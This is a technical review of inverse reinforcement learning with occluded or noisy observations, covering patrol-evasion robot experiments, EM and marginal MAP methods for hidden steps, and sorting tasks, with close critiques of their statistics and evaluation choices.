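Both learners watched two patrollers from a doorway and then tried to reach a goal without being seen. Bogert and Doshi simulated this task on two maps. The smaller map is a hallway where the patrollers drive back and forth, with two possible goals. The larger is part of an office floor with two patrolled hallways, side rooms and a goal near the lifts.

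A patroller can move forward one cell, stop, turn left, turn right or turn around. One action in three fails, and the patroller then takes a different action at random. On the small map, the reward features record whether an action moved the patroller out of its cell and whether the patroller turned around at a particular place. The larger map adds features for entering, occupying and leaving rooms. A patroller facing the learner spots it from about three cells away.

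A single MDP could describe both patrollers together, but it would be large. Two patrollers with 124 states each have 15,376 joint states, and the joint state is partly hidden whenever only one of them is in view. Bogert and Doshi therefore gave each patroller its own MDP and fitted its reward to the visible states alone. For every feature k, the learner looks for a policy π that satisfies

Σ μ(s) φₖ(s, π(s)) = φ̂ₖ, summed over the visible states

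Here μ(s) is how often the patroller would visit state s under π, and φ̂ₖ is the total for feature k in the learner's observations.

The hidden states still affect this comparison somewhat, because the learner computes the visits by following the policy through the whole map. Suppose a patroller drives up and down a corridor of ten cells and the learner sees only the first four. If the patroller turns at the tenth cell, a round trip takes 20 steps, 8 of them (40 per cent) in view. If it turns at the eighth, the trip takes 16 steps and half are in view, so the learner can tell the two patrols apart without seeing either turn. But a patroller that turns at the eighth cell and lingers there for four steps is also in view 40 per cent of the time. Bogert (2016) points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications* that several explanations can fit the visible part equally well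 and differ in the hidden part.

The method is also slow to fit. Features that are active only out of view have no usable gradient, so the learner uses the Nelder–Mead method, which compares the results of different sets of weights. To save time, it scores each set partly by how much less value the patroller's observed actions have than the best actions under the resulting reward. An observed action that ties for best has no such loss, so this shortcut cannot distinguish rewards that differ only in which actions tie for best.

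### A game for two patrollers in a corridor

The patrollers follow their own policies until they approach each other head-on in a hallway. Getting past each other then takes up to three time steps. The meeting-aware learner models this encounter as a game. The table gives example payoffs, with the row patroller's first.

| | Sidestep | Turn left or right | Turn around | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
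| Sidestep | **5, 5** | 5, 1 | **5, 5** | **5, 5** |
| Turn left or right | 1, 5 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Turn around | **5, 5** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Stop | **5, 5** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

The entries in bold are the Nash equilibria, the pairs of actions from which neither patroller would gain by changing its action alone. In these equilibria, either both patrollers sidestep, or one sidesteps while the other stops or turns around. Both stopping is not an equilibrium, because each patroller would get 0 and either could raise its payoff to 5 by sidestepping. The payoffs are assumptions about which actions resolve a meeting, and the learner does not infer them from the patrollers' behaviour.

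If the learner sees a meeting, it builds a game whose only equilibrium is the behaviour it saw. If the meetings happen out of view, it keeps all five possible equilibria, simulates the patrol with each, and weights each one in proportion to e⁻ᵈ, where d is the total difference between the simulated and observed visits to the visible states. If d were 0.2 for one equilibrium and 1.2 for another, the first would get about 2.7 times the weight of the second.

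Bogert later tracked these weights during the search. They swung wildly from one equilibrium to another in the early rounds, and the vast majority of runs ended with two or three equilibria sharing nearly all the weight, however much the learner could see. He had expected the weights to start roughly equal and converge on a single equilibrium. In fact, one patroller always sidestepped while the other stopped. Some ways of passing delay the patrollers by similar amounts, so the visit counts may not distinguish them. The advantage of modelling meetings therefore seems to come largely from allowing for an interruption, and less from knowing exactly how the patrollers resolve it.

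The game takes longer to solve with more patrollers, because the number of ways to resolve a meeting grows exponentially. In Bogert's simulations of the small map, the average solving time rose from 156 seconds for two patrollers to about 1,350 seconds for four. With more than four, meetings became so frequent that modelling them as brief interruptions of separate patrols no longer made sense.

### How a wider view lowered accuracy

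Bogert and Doshi varied how much the learners could see, averaging 200 runs per data point on the small map and 400 on the large one. The meeting-aware learner's accuracy rose with visibility on both maps. The meeting-blind learner's accuracy declined, and with a full view it was back at its 10 per cent level. The gap between them widened as visibility increased, and the overall difference was statistically significant on both maps (p < 0.025).

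Bogert and Doshi had not expected the decline. They attribute it to meetings between patrollers, which a wider view reveals. No policy for a single patroller can reproduce how two patrollers behave when they meet, so the learner that does not model meetings probably treats that behaviour as noise.

This "noise" can be large. Suppose a patroller drives through a cell 20 times and on four of those trips stops there for three steps to let the other patroller pass. Ignoring failed actions, the learner records 20 forward moves and 12 stops in the same state, so 37.5 per cent of the actions are stops. The patroller's MDP allows for failures, but if these are spread evenly over the other four actions, they turn a forward move into a stop only about 8 per cent of the time. The learner has to account for the excess through the reward, for example by lowering the weight on moving. That weight applies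 in every cell, so lowering it can alter the predicted actions in places where the patrollers never meet. If the meetings had happened out of view, the learner would not have recorded the extra stops.

The decline is more striking because a wider view also gave the learners more data. More data usually reduces random error, but it does not correct a model that leaves out the cause of the behaviour.

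Restricting the comparison to visible states does not by itself cause the decline. Bogert tested that method on small random MDPs with six states, four actions and a single expert, so there were no meetings. The learner received ten trajectories of ten steps each, with zero to six states hidden. Over 1,000 trials at each level of visibility, accuracy rose and inverse learning error fell steadily as more states became visible. These problems are much smaller than the patrol, but the results support Bogert and Doshi's explanation that the decline came from the missing model of meetings.

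*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that a learner with a wrong model of how the expert behaves will almost always infer a wrong reward. This does not by itself mean that LBA will fall, because a wrong reward can still produce the right actions.

Some errors in the model are much less harmful. Villin and colleagues consider experts whose behaviour a slightly different reward would explain, such as a person slightly mistaken about the task's aim. They prove that the learned reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. This result does not cover the patrollers' meetings, because a reward that depends only on one patroller's position, direction and action is the same whether or not another robot is in the way. No small change to that reward can explain why the patroller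 stops on some trips and drives on during others.

*Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (2025) first learns an individual policy for each agent, ignoring the other agents. It then models their interaction as the Nash equilibrium of a game in which each agent trades off an objective that depends on the others against staying close to its individual policy. With only 50 demonstrations, the combined policy was significantly safer than the individual policies, no less efficient, and comparable to the true policy.

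### Reaching the goal

The meeting-aware learner's success also rose with visibility and observation time. It needed about 350 seconds of observation to match the fully informed robot. In one successful run on the large map, the learner ducked into a side room while a patroller passed, then continued to the goal. The meeting-blind learner's success did not reliably improve with either a wider view or more observation time.

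In runs with equal LBA, the meeting-blind learner reached the goal less often than the other learner, and Bogert reports that its success rate even declined as its accuracy approached 100 per cent. It came this close to 100 per cent without modelling meetings, which suggests that meetings counted for very little in its score. They matter much more when the learner predicts a patroller's route. If a patroller stops for three steps to let the other one pass, a prediction that ignores the meeting puts it three cells too far along, and after two such meetings the error can be six cells. Because patrollers can spot an intruder three cells away, errors of this size are enough to make a run fail when the learner could have departed safely.

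Bogert and Doshi pooled runs with similar accuracy from all levels of visibility, which may have contributed to the decline in success. Because the meeting-blind learner lost accuracy as its view widened, many of its most accurate runs probably came from partial views, where it would often have had to predict the patrollers' routes from older sightings. Comparing runs at equal accuracy and equal visibility would separate this effect from that of the missing model of meetings.

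The trials with physical robots tested only the meeting-aware learner, with about 10 per cent of the cells in view. Three TurtleBots, small wheeled robots with a camera and a depth sensor, served as the learner and the patrollers, and recognised one another by colour. The success rate started low and rose to about 60 per cent with longer observation. Bogert and Doshi found no statistically significant difference from simulations with the same visibility. However, there were only ten runs for each observation time, and six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between roughly 30 and 80 per cent. The trials show that the method can work on real robots with a very narrow view, but they did not test whether a wider view would help, or whether it would mislead a physical learner that ignored meetings.

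### When the learner does not know how often actions fail

In the 2014 experiment, the learner was given the patrollers' transition probabilities, including how often their actions failed. An intruder would rarely have this information. In *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion with State Transition Estimation* (Bogert and Doshi, 2015), the learner estimated the probabilities from its observations, but it still needed to be given the intended result of each action.

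Their method breaks an action down into components that must all work. Driving forward requires the left wheel, the right wheel, the navigation system and a floor that isn't slippery. If the components fail independently, the probability that the action succeeds is the product of their probabilities:

P(forward) = P(left wheel) × P(right wheel) × P(navigation) × P(floor)

In the 2015 model, turning left does not use the left wheel. If the learner sees 90 per cent of left turns succeed but only 72 per cent of forward moves, it can work out that the left wheel succeeds 80 per cent of the time (0.72 ÷ 0.9). The patroller uses the same wheel out of view, so the learner can apply this estimate to hidden parts of the map. When the observations fit many combinations of probabilities, the method chooses the one with the highest entropy.

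Across 200 simulated runs per data point, accuracy rose with both visibility and observation time. The success rate rose almost linearly with accuracy, to a maximum of about 60 per cent. The 2014 maximum was similar, but this is partly a coincidence, because the patrollers could now spot the learner from about six cells away instead of three.

Bogert's dissertation adds a test in which one patroller has a damaged left wheel. The learner correctly gave that wheel a lower probability of working than the right one, and in simulation it reached the goal more often than learners that assumed a fixed failure rate. A more conventional method that estimated the transitions without shared components did worse than leaving at a random moment. It ran out of time before finding a plan in every run with occlusion and in 90 per cent of runs without occlusion. A full view therefore helped little when the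 learner could not estimate how the patrollers moved.

The physical version of this test is much less informative. The table gives the number of successes in ten runs.

| Learner | One damaged wheel | No damage |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the transition probabilities | 6 | 5 |
| Assumes that 90 per cent of actions succeed | 5 | 4 |
| Leaves at a random moment | 4 | 2 |

Estimating the probabilities led to one more success in each condition, which could easily be chance. All three robots did better against the damaged patroller, which moved more slowly and so probably left more opportunities to get past. Success can therefore also rise because the patrol is easier to evade.

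### How far does the link between accuracy and success extend?

The almost linear relationship between accuracy and success reported in 2015 is between averages. For the dissertation's version of the graph, Bogert sorted the runs by accuracy, grouped them into blocks of 15, and averaged the success rate in each block. The graph starts at an accuracy of about 75 per cent, so it doesn't cover less accurate learners.

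Better accuracy may not have caused all of the rise in success. A learner with a wider view learns the patrollers' policies more accurately, but it is also more likely to have seen both patrollers recently when it plans its route, and either would raise the success rate. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving robots whose learned policies differ in accuracy the same last sightings and the same time to plan.

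The slope of the line also depends on the task. In 2017, Bogert and Doshi found that with three or more patrollers the success rate was low despite good accuracy, because getting past the patrollers at all became very difficult. They concluded that they would need a different task to evaluate their method with more experts. Computing time can also change the success rate, even when the patrol stays the same. Arora and colleagues' learner succeeded in about 65 per cent of runs with a full view when it updated its reward as observations arrived, but learning from all the observations at once never gave more than 40 per cent.

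With two patrollers, a suitable model and enough time, it is reasonable to expect better accuracy to bring more success. Even with two patrollers, however, the 2014 learner that ignored their meetings became less successful at the highest accuracies. Anyone who changes the number of patrollers, their detection range or the time limit would have to measure the relationship again.

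## Does inferring the hidden steps reduce the error?

Learners that infer the hidden steps do much better than learners that leave them out of their counts, but not always better than a learner that compares only the visible states, such as Bogert and Doshi's from 2014. Most of the evidence comes from two methods. Bogert and colleagues' 2016 method alternates between estimating the hidden steps and refitting the reward. Suresh and Doshi's 2021 method adds up the probabilities of all the ways to fill a gap and also allows for errors in what the learner sees.

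### One missing step

In the earlier example, the robot makes ten trips across the nine squares, always by one of the six shortest routes. The learner sees eight clean trips and one through the mud. On the tenth trip, a passer-by blocks the view for one step. The learner sees the robot in the bottom-middle square, loses sight of it, and next sees it just below the station. In between, the robot must have been either in the bottom-right corner or in the mud.

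Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts with any weight w for mud, say 0. In the first half of each round, the E-step, the learner works out how likely each way of filling the gap is under the current weight. In the maximum-entropy model a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so

P(mud) = eʷ / (1 + eʷ)

With w = 0, this is one half. The learner adds half a muddy trip to its count, making 1.5 out of ten, rather than choosing between the two possibilities.

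In the second half, the M-step, the learner treats that count as observed and fits the weight in the usual way. Four of the six routes are muddy, so the model's expected share of muddy trips is 4eʷ / (2 + 4eʷ). Setting this to 0.15 gives w = −2.43. The next round starts from this new weight, which makes the muddy explanation of the gap much less likely.

| Round | Chance that the hidden step was in the mud | Muddy trips counted | Refitted weight |
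|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.500 | −2.43 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 1.081 | −2.80 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 1.057 | −2.83 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 1.056 | −2.83 |

A learner that ignored the gap would have counted one muddy trip in ten and arrived at −2.89. The difference is small because only one step is missing. Filling the gap with its most likely content would also have given −2.89, and the error from this method grows with the number of gaps. Over 100 such gaps, the learner would record no muddy crossings when it should expect between five and six. Bogert and colleagues rejected this method for tasks in which actions often fail or several actions explain a move about equally well.

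In general, the E-step computes an expected total for every feature:

φ̂ₖ = Σ P̃(Y) Σ P(Z | Y, θ) × (total of feature k over Y and Z)

Y is the visible part of a trajectory and P̃(Y) is its share of the observations. The inner sum runs over every possible hidden part Z, and θ is the current set of weights. When actions can fail, P(Z | Y, θ) also includes the transition probabilities. The formula also works when the hidden part is a component of an action, such as the force of a grip.

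The rounds stop when the weights no longer change. In the mud example every starting weight leads to the same result, but larger problems can have several stopping points, some worse than others. Bogert and colleagues therefore used ten random starts in their simulations and kept the result with the highest entropy. They also proved that the weights that make the visible steps most likely also solve the maximum-entropy problem with the filled-in totals, if complete trajectories follow the exponential form above. The method may still miss those weights, because each run is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum.

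### Adding a prior and a model of the sensor

Marginal MAP inference, short for marginal maximum a posteriori, searches for the weights that maximise

log P(θ) + Σ log Σ P(Y, Z | θ)

The first term is a prior, the probability of the weights before the learner has seen any data. The inner sum again runs over all ways of filling the gap. This version models the expert as choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value.

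Suppose that under the current weights the robot in the bottom-middle square goes right with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.3. From the corner it then goes up with probability 0.8, and from the mud it goes right with probability 0.4. The two explanations of the gap have probabilities of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which sum to 0.60, so this part of the trip contributes log 0.60 to the total. The learner moves the weights in the direction that raises the total fastest, then recomputes the policy and repeats.

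Suresh and Doshi allow for observer noise by multiplying in the observation model's probability for each reading. In their fugitive task, the drone can mistake the goal for the far end of a tunnel. Suppose the current reward makes the goal four times as likely as the far end, and the sensors make this mistake 30 per cent of the time when the fugitive is at the goal. The probability that the fugitive is at the goal but the reading shows the far end is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability that the fugitive is at the far end and the reading is right is 0.2. Given a far-end reading, the probability that the fugitive is at the goal is therefore 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.2), or 55 per cent.

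A long gap can be filled in many ways, so the algorithm first narrows the candidates. It searches forwards from the last reading before the gap and backwards from the first reading after it, and keeps only what both searches can reach. For a ten-step gap with four possible continuations at every step, two five-step searches generate about 2,000 sequences in total, instead of over a million.

EM and marginal MAP both look for weights that make the visible steps likely after summing over the hidden ones. They differ in the prior, the model of how the expert chooses and the way they search for the optimum. If one performs better, the reason must be one of these differences, since both methods infer the hidden steps.

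### The fugitive under the trees

In Bogert and colleagues' 2016 experiment, the fugitive moves in one of four directions and goes the intended way 90 per cent of the time. Its reward has three features: a negative reward for every move, a safe square and a penalty square. Each learner received up to 50 trajectories of five steps, and they averaged 100 runs for every data point.

Without forest, EM and ordinary maximum-entropy IRL had the same inverse learning error (ILE), as expected, because no steps were hidden. With fixed forest cover, the ILE of ordinary IRL, which ignored the gaps, stayed well above zero no matter how many trajectories were used, while EM's eventually reached zero. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

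The learner that matched the expert only in visible states also reached zero, and with no forest it did slightly better than the other two. Inferring the hidden steps was therefore unnecessary when the cover was fixed. The learner that failed compared a full prediction with an incomplete record, as if the fugitive had never entered the forest.

EM's particular advantage is that it still works when the occlusion changes between trajectories. With high and randomly varying occlusion, its error again fell as the number of trajectories grew. The other two methods could not run in this test, so it does not show how much EM improves on an alternative. One possible baseline would compare each trajectory with the model's predictions for the squares visible during that trajectory.

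Suresh and Doshi tested the 2021 method, marginal MAP, on a similar task, using a four-by-four grid with a safe square and two places to avoid (a river and a group of soldiers). They compared it with an EM learner, to which they added the same sensor model, and with an older Bayesian learner that ignored both gaps and noise. Each data point was an average over ten batches of ten trajectories. In one series of tests they hid 10 to 40 per cent of the steps, with noise at 0 or 30 per cent. In another they hid nothing and raised the noise from 20 to 45 per cent.

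Every learner's error rose as the data got worse. It rose most for the learner that ignored the gaps and noise and least for marginal MAP, whose lead over EM was clearest at 30 per cent noise. Marginal MAP and the learner that ignored the gaps and noise are both Bayesian and had the same prior and the same model of the expert's choices, so comparing them gives good evidence that accounting for gaps and noise helps. The comparison with EM is harder to interpret because EM had no prior, while the Bayesian learners' prior favoured weights near −1, and the true weights for the river and the soldiers were −0.5 and −1. Giving marginal MAP a flat prior would show how much of its lead over EM came from the prior.

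Suresh and Doshi also compared the weights directly in one setting, with 30 per cent noise and four hidden steps in each 15-step trajectory:

| | River | Soldiers | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | −0.5 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Learned weight | −0.72 | −0.84 | 0.69 |

The learned weights are in the right order, but their proportions are wrong. The reward for reaching the goal is a tenth of the penalty for meeting the soldiers in the true reward function, but about four fifths of it in the learned one. A fugitive with the learned reward function would accept much more danger for a faster route.

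Longer gaps are a serious obstacle for EM. In the patrol task, where the learner follows two robots for up to 180 steps, the possible hidden sequences soon become too many to list. Bogert and Doshi solved this in 2017 with Gibbs sampling. Their learner fills every gap with a possible sequence, then repeatedly redraws small pieces of it, each conditioned on the steps around it. It averages the feature totals over many redraws instead of computing the exact sum.

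In simulations with 230 runs per data point, redrawing one patroller's state and action together gave the highest learned behaviour accuracy (LBA) when the learner saw little of the patrol. The method that used only visible states varied much more from run to run, but caught up as the learner saw more. Redrawing larger pieces should need fewer repetitions, but each repetition took so long that many runs reached the 25-minute limit before completing enough of them.

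### When the observations are wrong or belong to someone else

A camera pointed at an expert also records other people and objects, so the learner has to work out which observations the expert caused. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) extends EM by giving every observation a hidden label for its source. The method estimates the labels, the expert's steps and the sensor's behaviour together, then refits the reward.

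The first test used a five-by-five grid, with 20 trips and 40 observations at every step. The observations were split equally among the expert and up to 13 distracting sources, so with all 13, only about three of the 40 came from the expert. A learner that attributed every observation to the expert had no error without distracting sources, but its error rose rapidly once there were any. The full method received a rough hint about each observation's source, which favoured the right source four times out of five. Its error stayed close to that of a learner given the expert's true path.

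The second test simulated a robot sorting onions on a conveyor belt. The learner's camera also picked up other onions, a person in front of the robot and a second person whose blue shirt matched the colour of the robot's gripper. A mirror behind the robot sometimes showed what the learner could not see directly. A learner given the true trajectories needed only two sorts to reach zero error, one of a good onion and one of a blemished onion. The full method came close to zero error with four or more sorts.

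One baseline chose the single most likely state and action at each step, which Bogert and Doshi describe as an approximation of common practice. Its error did not fall with more trajectories. If the software regularly mistakes a blue shirt for the gripper, further recordings repeat the mistake. When the researchers removed the distractions, every method reached zero error with two trajectories.

Marginal MAP requires the user to supply the sensor's error rates. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2022) removes that requirement. The learner describes each observation by yes-or-no features, such as whether the onion is blemished or is going into the bin. It then uses the vision software's confidence scores for its own labels to estimate how often the camera gets each feature right. Because many situations share the same features,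 the estimates also apply to situations the learner has not yet seen.

The learner reached an LBA of 96 per cent from videos of a person sorting onions. A simpler version that treated every observation as correct when estimating the error rates stayed at around 70 per cent, and AIRL, the adversarial method, never exceeded 48 per cent. The learner's method assumes that the camera's errors on different features are independent. This may be unrealistic, because poor lighting could make the software misread both the onion and the hand at once.

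### How many trials are 24 balls?

In the ball-sorting test, where the grip force was hidden, each learner watched one person sort 24 balls once. Six balls were hard and black, six soft and red, six hard and white, and six soft and green.

The learner's policy treats all six balls of a type in the same way, so the damage depends on two decisions, one for red clay and one for green, and the 24 balls are not independent tests. The learner that ignored the grip got both decisions wrong and crushed 11 of the 12 clay balls. The method restricted to visible data got green wrong and damaged 5 balls. EM got both right and damaged none. A significance test comparing 11 crushed balls with none would mainly confirm that a firm grip crushes clay, however small the p-value. The researchers would have to repeat the learning with recordings of different people to find out how reliably EM infers the grip.

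The number of dropped balls is even less informative. The restricted method dropped three and EM dropped one. According to the robot's own model, a gentle grip drops a ball 17 per cent of the time and a firm one 11 per cent. If each ball faces that risk once, the expected number of drops is 3.7 for the restricted method, which also handled the hard balls gently, and 3.4 for EM.

Bogert and colleagues published the weights behind these policies. The control in this table is the learner that was told the grip.

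| What the weight rewards | EM | Control | Ignores the grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard black ball in bin 1 | 0.1622 | 0.0002 | 0.2213 |
| Soft red ball in bin 1 | 0.1033 | 0.0001 | 0.2456 |
| Hard white ball in bin 2 | 0.1879 | 0.0002 | 0.2700 |
| Soft green ball in bin 2 | 0.1647 | 0.00006 | 0.2590 |
| Handling red balls gently | 0.3700 | 0.5000 | 0 |
| Handling green balls gently | 0.0109 | 0.4991 | 0 |
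| Balls damaged | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The other six weights are zero in all three columns. EM and the control have the same policy, but EM puts 62 per cent of its total weight on the right bins and the control less than 0.1 per cent. The control's tiny bin weights are still enough to determine the bin, because no other weight depends on it.

The L2 distance from EM's weights to the control's is 0.60, but the distance to those of the learner that crushed the clay is only 0.42. The order is the same after scaling all three sets of weights to equal length. Judging EM by these distances would suggest that it had learned much the same thing as the learner that failed.

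EM's reward and the control's reward produce the same policy, but a small change in the risk of dropping a ball would alter it under EM's reward. Gripping a green ball gently raises that risk by 6 percentage points, to 17 per cent. If a dropped ball earns nothing, this lowers the expected reward under EM by 0.06 × 0.1647 = 0.0099, slightly less than the 0.0109 bonus for gentleness. If the risk were 18 per cent, the loss would be 0.0115 and a robot with EM's reward would crush the green balls. Under the control's reward, the bonus is over 100,000 times the loss. This calculation counts the bonus once per ball, and counting it for several gentle movements would widen EM's margin.

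### Fifty onions and an unnamed reward

In the recordings of a person sorting onions, passers-by hid only about four of the average 135 steps per trajectory, or 3 per cent. Suresh and Doshi created higher levels of occlusion by deleting states at random. This leaves short gaps, averaging less than two steps even when 40 per cent of the states are missing. A person who stands in front of the camera hides many steps in a row, so the results probably make heavy occlusion look easier to handle than it is.

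Marginal MAP had a significantly lower ILE than EM on these recordings and ran more than ten times as fast. On the small fugitive grid, EM was slightly faster.

It is unclear which reward the researchers assumed for the human sorter when they computed this ILE. In the 2022 conference version of the paper, they compute both policies' values under "the true MDP" but don't specify its reward. Suresh (2024) also describes the experiment in *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* without naming the reward.

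The researchers may have computed ILE using weights they wrote down for correct sorting, in which case it measures how well the learner recovered their idea of the task. Or they may have used a reward learned from the recordings before deleting any states. ILE would then measure how much the result changes when states are deleted, and a method that learned the wrong reward from the full recordings could still score well. The simulated onion task of 2021 did not have this problem, because the expert was a robot whose reward Bogert and Doshi had chosen. Bogert and colleagues avoided it in the ball-sorting test by judging the robot's work instead of computing an ILE.

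Suresh and Doshi also had a physical robot arm sort 50 artificial onions with each learned policy:

| | Marginal MAP | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 of 30 | 16 of 25 |
| Good onions put in the bin | 2 of 20 | 10 of 25 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.615 |
| Recall | 0.767 | 0.64 |

The two robots sorted different mixes of onions, which affects precision slightly. With 25 onions of each kind and the same error rates, marginal MAP's precision would have been about 0.88. If each onion counts as an independent trial, the difference in precision is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02), but the difference in recall could easily be (p ≈ 0.4).

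Even the result for precision compares only one learned policy with another, so it does not show that marginal MAP would do better again with different recordings. The arm also relied on vision software that sometimes misclassified onions, so it could put a good onion in the bin while following a perfect policy. A third run with a hand-written sorting policy would have shown how many of the mistakes came from the camera and the arm.

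The 2022 study by Arora and colleagues did include the expert in its sorting test, which used 24 simulated onions, half of them blemished. The expert binned 7 of the 12 blemished onions and no good ones. The learner binned 8 blemished onions, only one more than the expert, and 1 good one. Its recall was therefore 67 per cent, against the expert's 58 per cent.

### Information that leaves no trace

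EM could infer the grip from how long each action took. If gentle and firm movements had taken equally long, the E-step could not have used the recordings to tell them apart.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, examines this kind of problem in robots that learn from human operators. It compares three ways of demonstrating a task in which the robot must choose an arm to pick up a block, with 30 trials for each. If the operator knows where the block is and chooses an arm before the block appears in the robot's camera view, the recording does not contain the reason for the choice, and more recordings of the same kind do not supply it. Giving the operator the same view as the robot did not solve the problem if the operator already knew the block's position. The paper recommends that operators search for the object during the demonstration,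 so that the recordings include the search and what it revealed.

That remedy cannot be applied to existing data, such as hospital records. EM and marginal MAP require the analyst to know which steps or parts of actions are missing, and what they could have been. In a hospital dataset, the missing information may be something nobody thought to record, such as how a patient looked. Benac and colleagues instead estimate how much information the decision-maker may have had that is missing from the data. They tested their algorithm on artificial navigation tasks, a simulator of cancer treatment and records from intensive care.

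## Why can equally accurate learners differ in success rate?

Inferring hidden steps takes computing time, which neither LBA nor ILE measures. A robot that works out a patrol correctly but too late still fails. Arora and colleagues showed how much this can matter by comparing two ways of running EM on the same observations of a patrol. The two learners predicted the patrollers about equally well, but with a full view, one succeeded about 65 per cent of the time and the other at most 40 per cent.

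### Updating a running average

The less successful learner was a batch learner, which receives all its trajectories at once. Whenever it revises the reward weights, it has to fill every gap in every trajectory again and recompute the feature totals.

The incremental learner works in sessions, each with one new trajectory of five steps. Between sessions it keeps only the number of trajectories so far, their average feature totals and the latest weights. It then combines the old average with the new trajectory:

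new average = (n × old average + m × average of the new trajectories) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of earlier trajectories and m the number of new ones. Suppose the stored average for turning round is 0.30 after four trajectories, and the fifth trajectory, with its gaps filled, has a total of 0.80. The new average is (4 × 0.30 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.40. The learner refits the weights to this average and discards the trajectory.

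The stored average is exactly what the batch learner would compute when the expert is fully visible, but only an approximation under occlusion, because the incremental learner fills early gaps using its early weights and never revises them. If it estimated 0.5 of a turn for the first trajectory when its later weights would have implied 0.1, the stored average would stay too high by 0.4 divided by the number of trajectories, which is 0.08 after five trajectories and 0.016 after 25. This may be why the incremental learner was slightly less accurate at first and then caught up.

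Arora and colleagues also tested an incremental learner that kept the stored average but restarted from random weights in every session. It took longer to learn, so part of the time saved comes from starting each search close to the previous answer. The rest comes from having only one short trajectory to fill in at a time.

They also proved a limit on how much worse the incremental learner's weights can explain the observations than the true weights do. For the error they chose, 239 trajectories are enough for 80 per cent confidence. The proof assumes independent trajectories, which is doubtful when they are consecutive pieces of one patrol. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2020) acknowledge this in *I2RL*, the longer journal version. The guarantee covers only the likelihood of the observations, not LBA or success.

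### High accuracy alongside a large loss of value

The main simulations used the hallway with two patrollers, 124 states for each patroller and six reward features. Arora and colleagues gave the learners up to about 25 trajectories, at 30 and 70 per cent visibility, and averaged 100 trials per data point. As the number of trajectories grew, the batch and incremental learners reached similar LBA and similar ILE. The incremental learner was faster throughout, and about four times as fast by the end.

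The two accuracy measures give quite different impressions of how good these learners were. LBA rose on charts whose scale runs up to 100 per cent. The charts for normalised ILE start at 30 per cent at both levels of visibility, which implies that even the best average was a loss of at least 30 per cent of the expert's value.

A loss that large is unlikely to come from mistakes about where the patrollers turn round. A patroller earned 0.57 for each move to a new cell and 0.43 for each turn in the right part of the hallways. If a full round takes 40 moves and four quarter turns, it earns 40 × 0.57 + 4 × 0.43 = 24.5, ignoring discounting and failed actions. A patroller that turned in the wrong places would lose the 1.72 earned by the turns, or 7 per cent. If it also turned back halfway each time, its average reward per step would be only about 15 per cent lower.

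The larger losses more likely come from states where the learned policy makes the patroller stop or keep turning on the spot. One such state can sharply lower the value of every state that leads to it, as in the corridor example. ILE also counts states that the real patrollers rarely enter. An intruder loses little from a bad prediction in those states, so a learner can have a high ILE and still achieve a reasonable success rate.

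### How much do timeouts explain?

The table gives the results that Arora and colleagues report for the simulated hallway, including the share of runs that ran out of time.

| | Batch | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts at low visibility | over 50% | under 4% |
| Timeouts with a full view | 10% | under 4% |
| Success with a full view | at most 40% | about 65% |

At low visibility, the batch learner had longer gaps to fill and more hidden steps to sample, so it often ran out of time. These timeouts alone kept its success rate below 50 per cent, however accurate its predictions were.

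With a full view, timeouts explain much less of the gap in success rate. Even if all of the batch learner's timeouts had been successes, its rate would have risen only to 50 per cent. Among the runs it finished in time, it succeeded in at most 44 per cent (0.40 / 0.90), while the incremental learner succeeded in at least 65 per cent. Timeouts do not explain this remaining gap of about 20 points.

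The batch learner may often have finished shortly before the limit. It would then have had less time to wait for an opening, and its last sightings of the patrollers might have been older. Arora and colleagues mention that other factors play a secondary role in success, but do not measure them. Recording when the learner finished learning in each run, and when it last saw each patroller, would test this explanation.

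Learning time also affected the comparison with the baseline that drew random reward weights and spent no time learning. Arora and colleagues note that the two learners' longer running times hurt their success rates at low visibility, and that the baseline did significantly worse than the incremental learner only when more of the patrol was visible. Learning about the patrollers can therefore be a poor use of a robot's time if it leaves too little time to act.

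### A time limit that changed with visibility

The chart of success against visibility is hard to interpret because the time limit changed as well:

| Visible share | Time limit |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1,650 seconds |
| 43% | 1,370 seconds |
| 73% | 300 seconds |
| 100% | 110 seconds |

Arora and colleagues based each time limit on average running times and included time for two rounds of the patrol, so that both learners had at least two chances to get past the patrollers. This aim is sensible, because a limit of 110 seconds at every level of visibility would probably have stopped most learners with a narrow view before they had learned a reward.

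But an average does not guarantee a slower learner any chances, and it gives a faster learner extra ones. The size of this advantage depends on visibility. The time limit with a full view includes two rounds of the patrol, so two rounds take at most 110 seconds and one takes at most 55. At 30 per cent visibility, a learner that finished 600 seconds early would have time for at least ten more rounds. With a full view, a learner could gain only a fraction of that.

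The chart probably understates the benefit of a wider view for a robot with a fixed deadline, because the learners with narrow views had up to 15 times as long. But it could overstate the benefit for a robot with no deadline, since many of the batch learner's failures at low visibility were timeouts.

Timeout rates are also hard to compare across levels of visibility, because the time limit at each level was based on average running times. A timeout rate of 10 per cent means only that few runs were much slower than usual for that level. The batch learner's rate fell from over 50 to 10 per cent even though the limit became much shorter, so its learning time must also have fallen sharply. Learning time in seconds is easier to compare, provided that the computer is the same.

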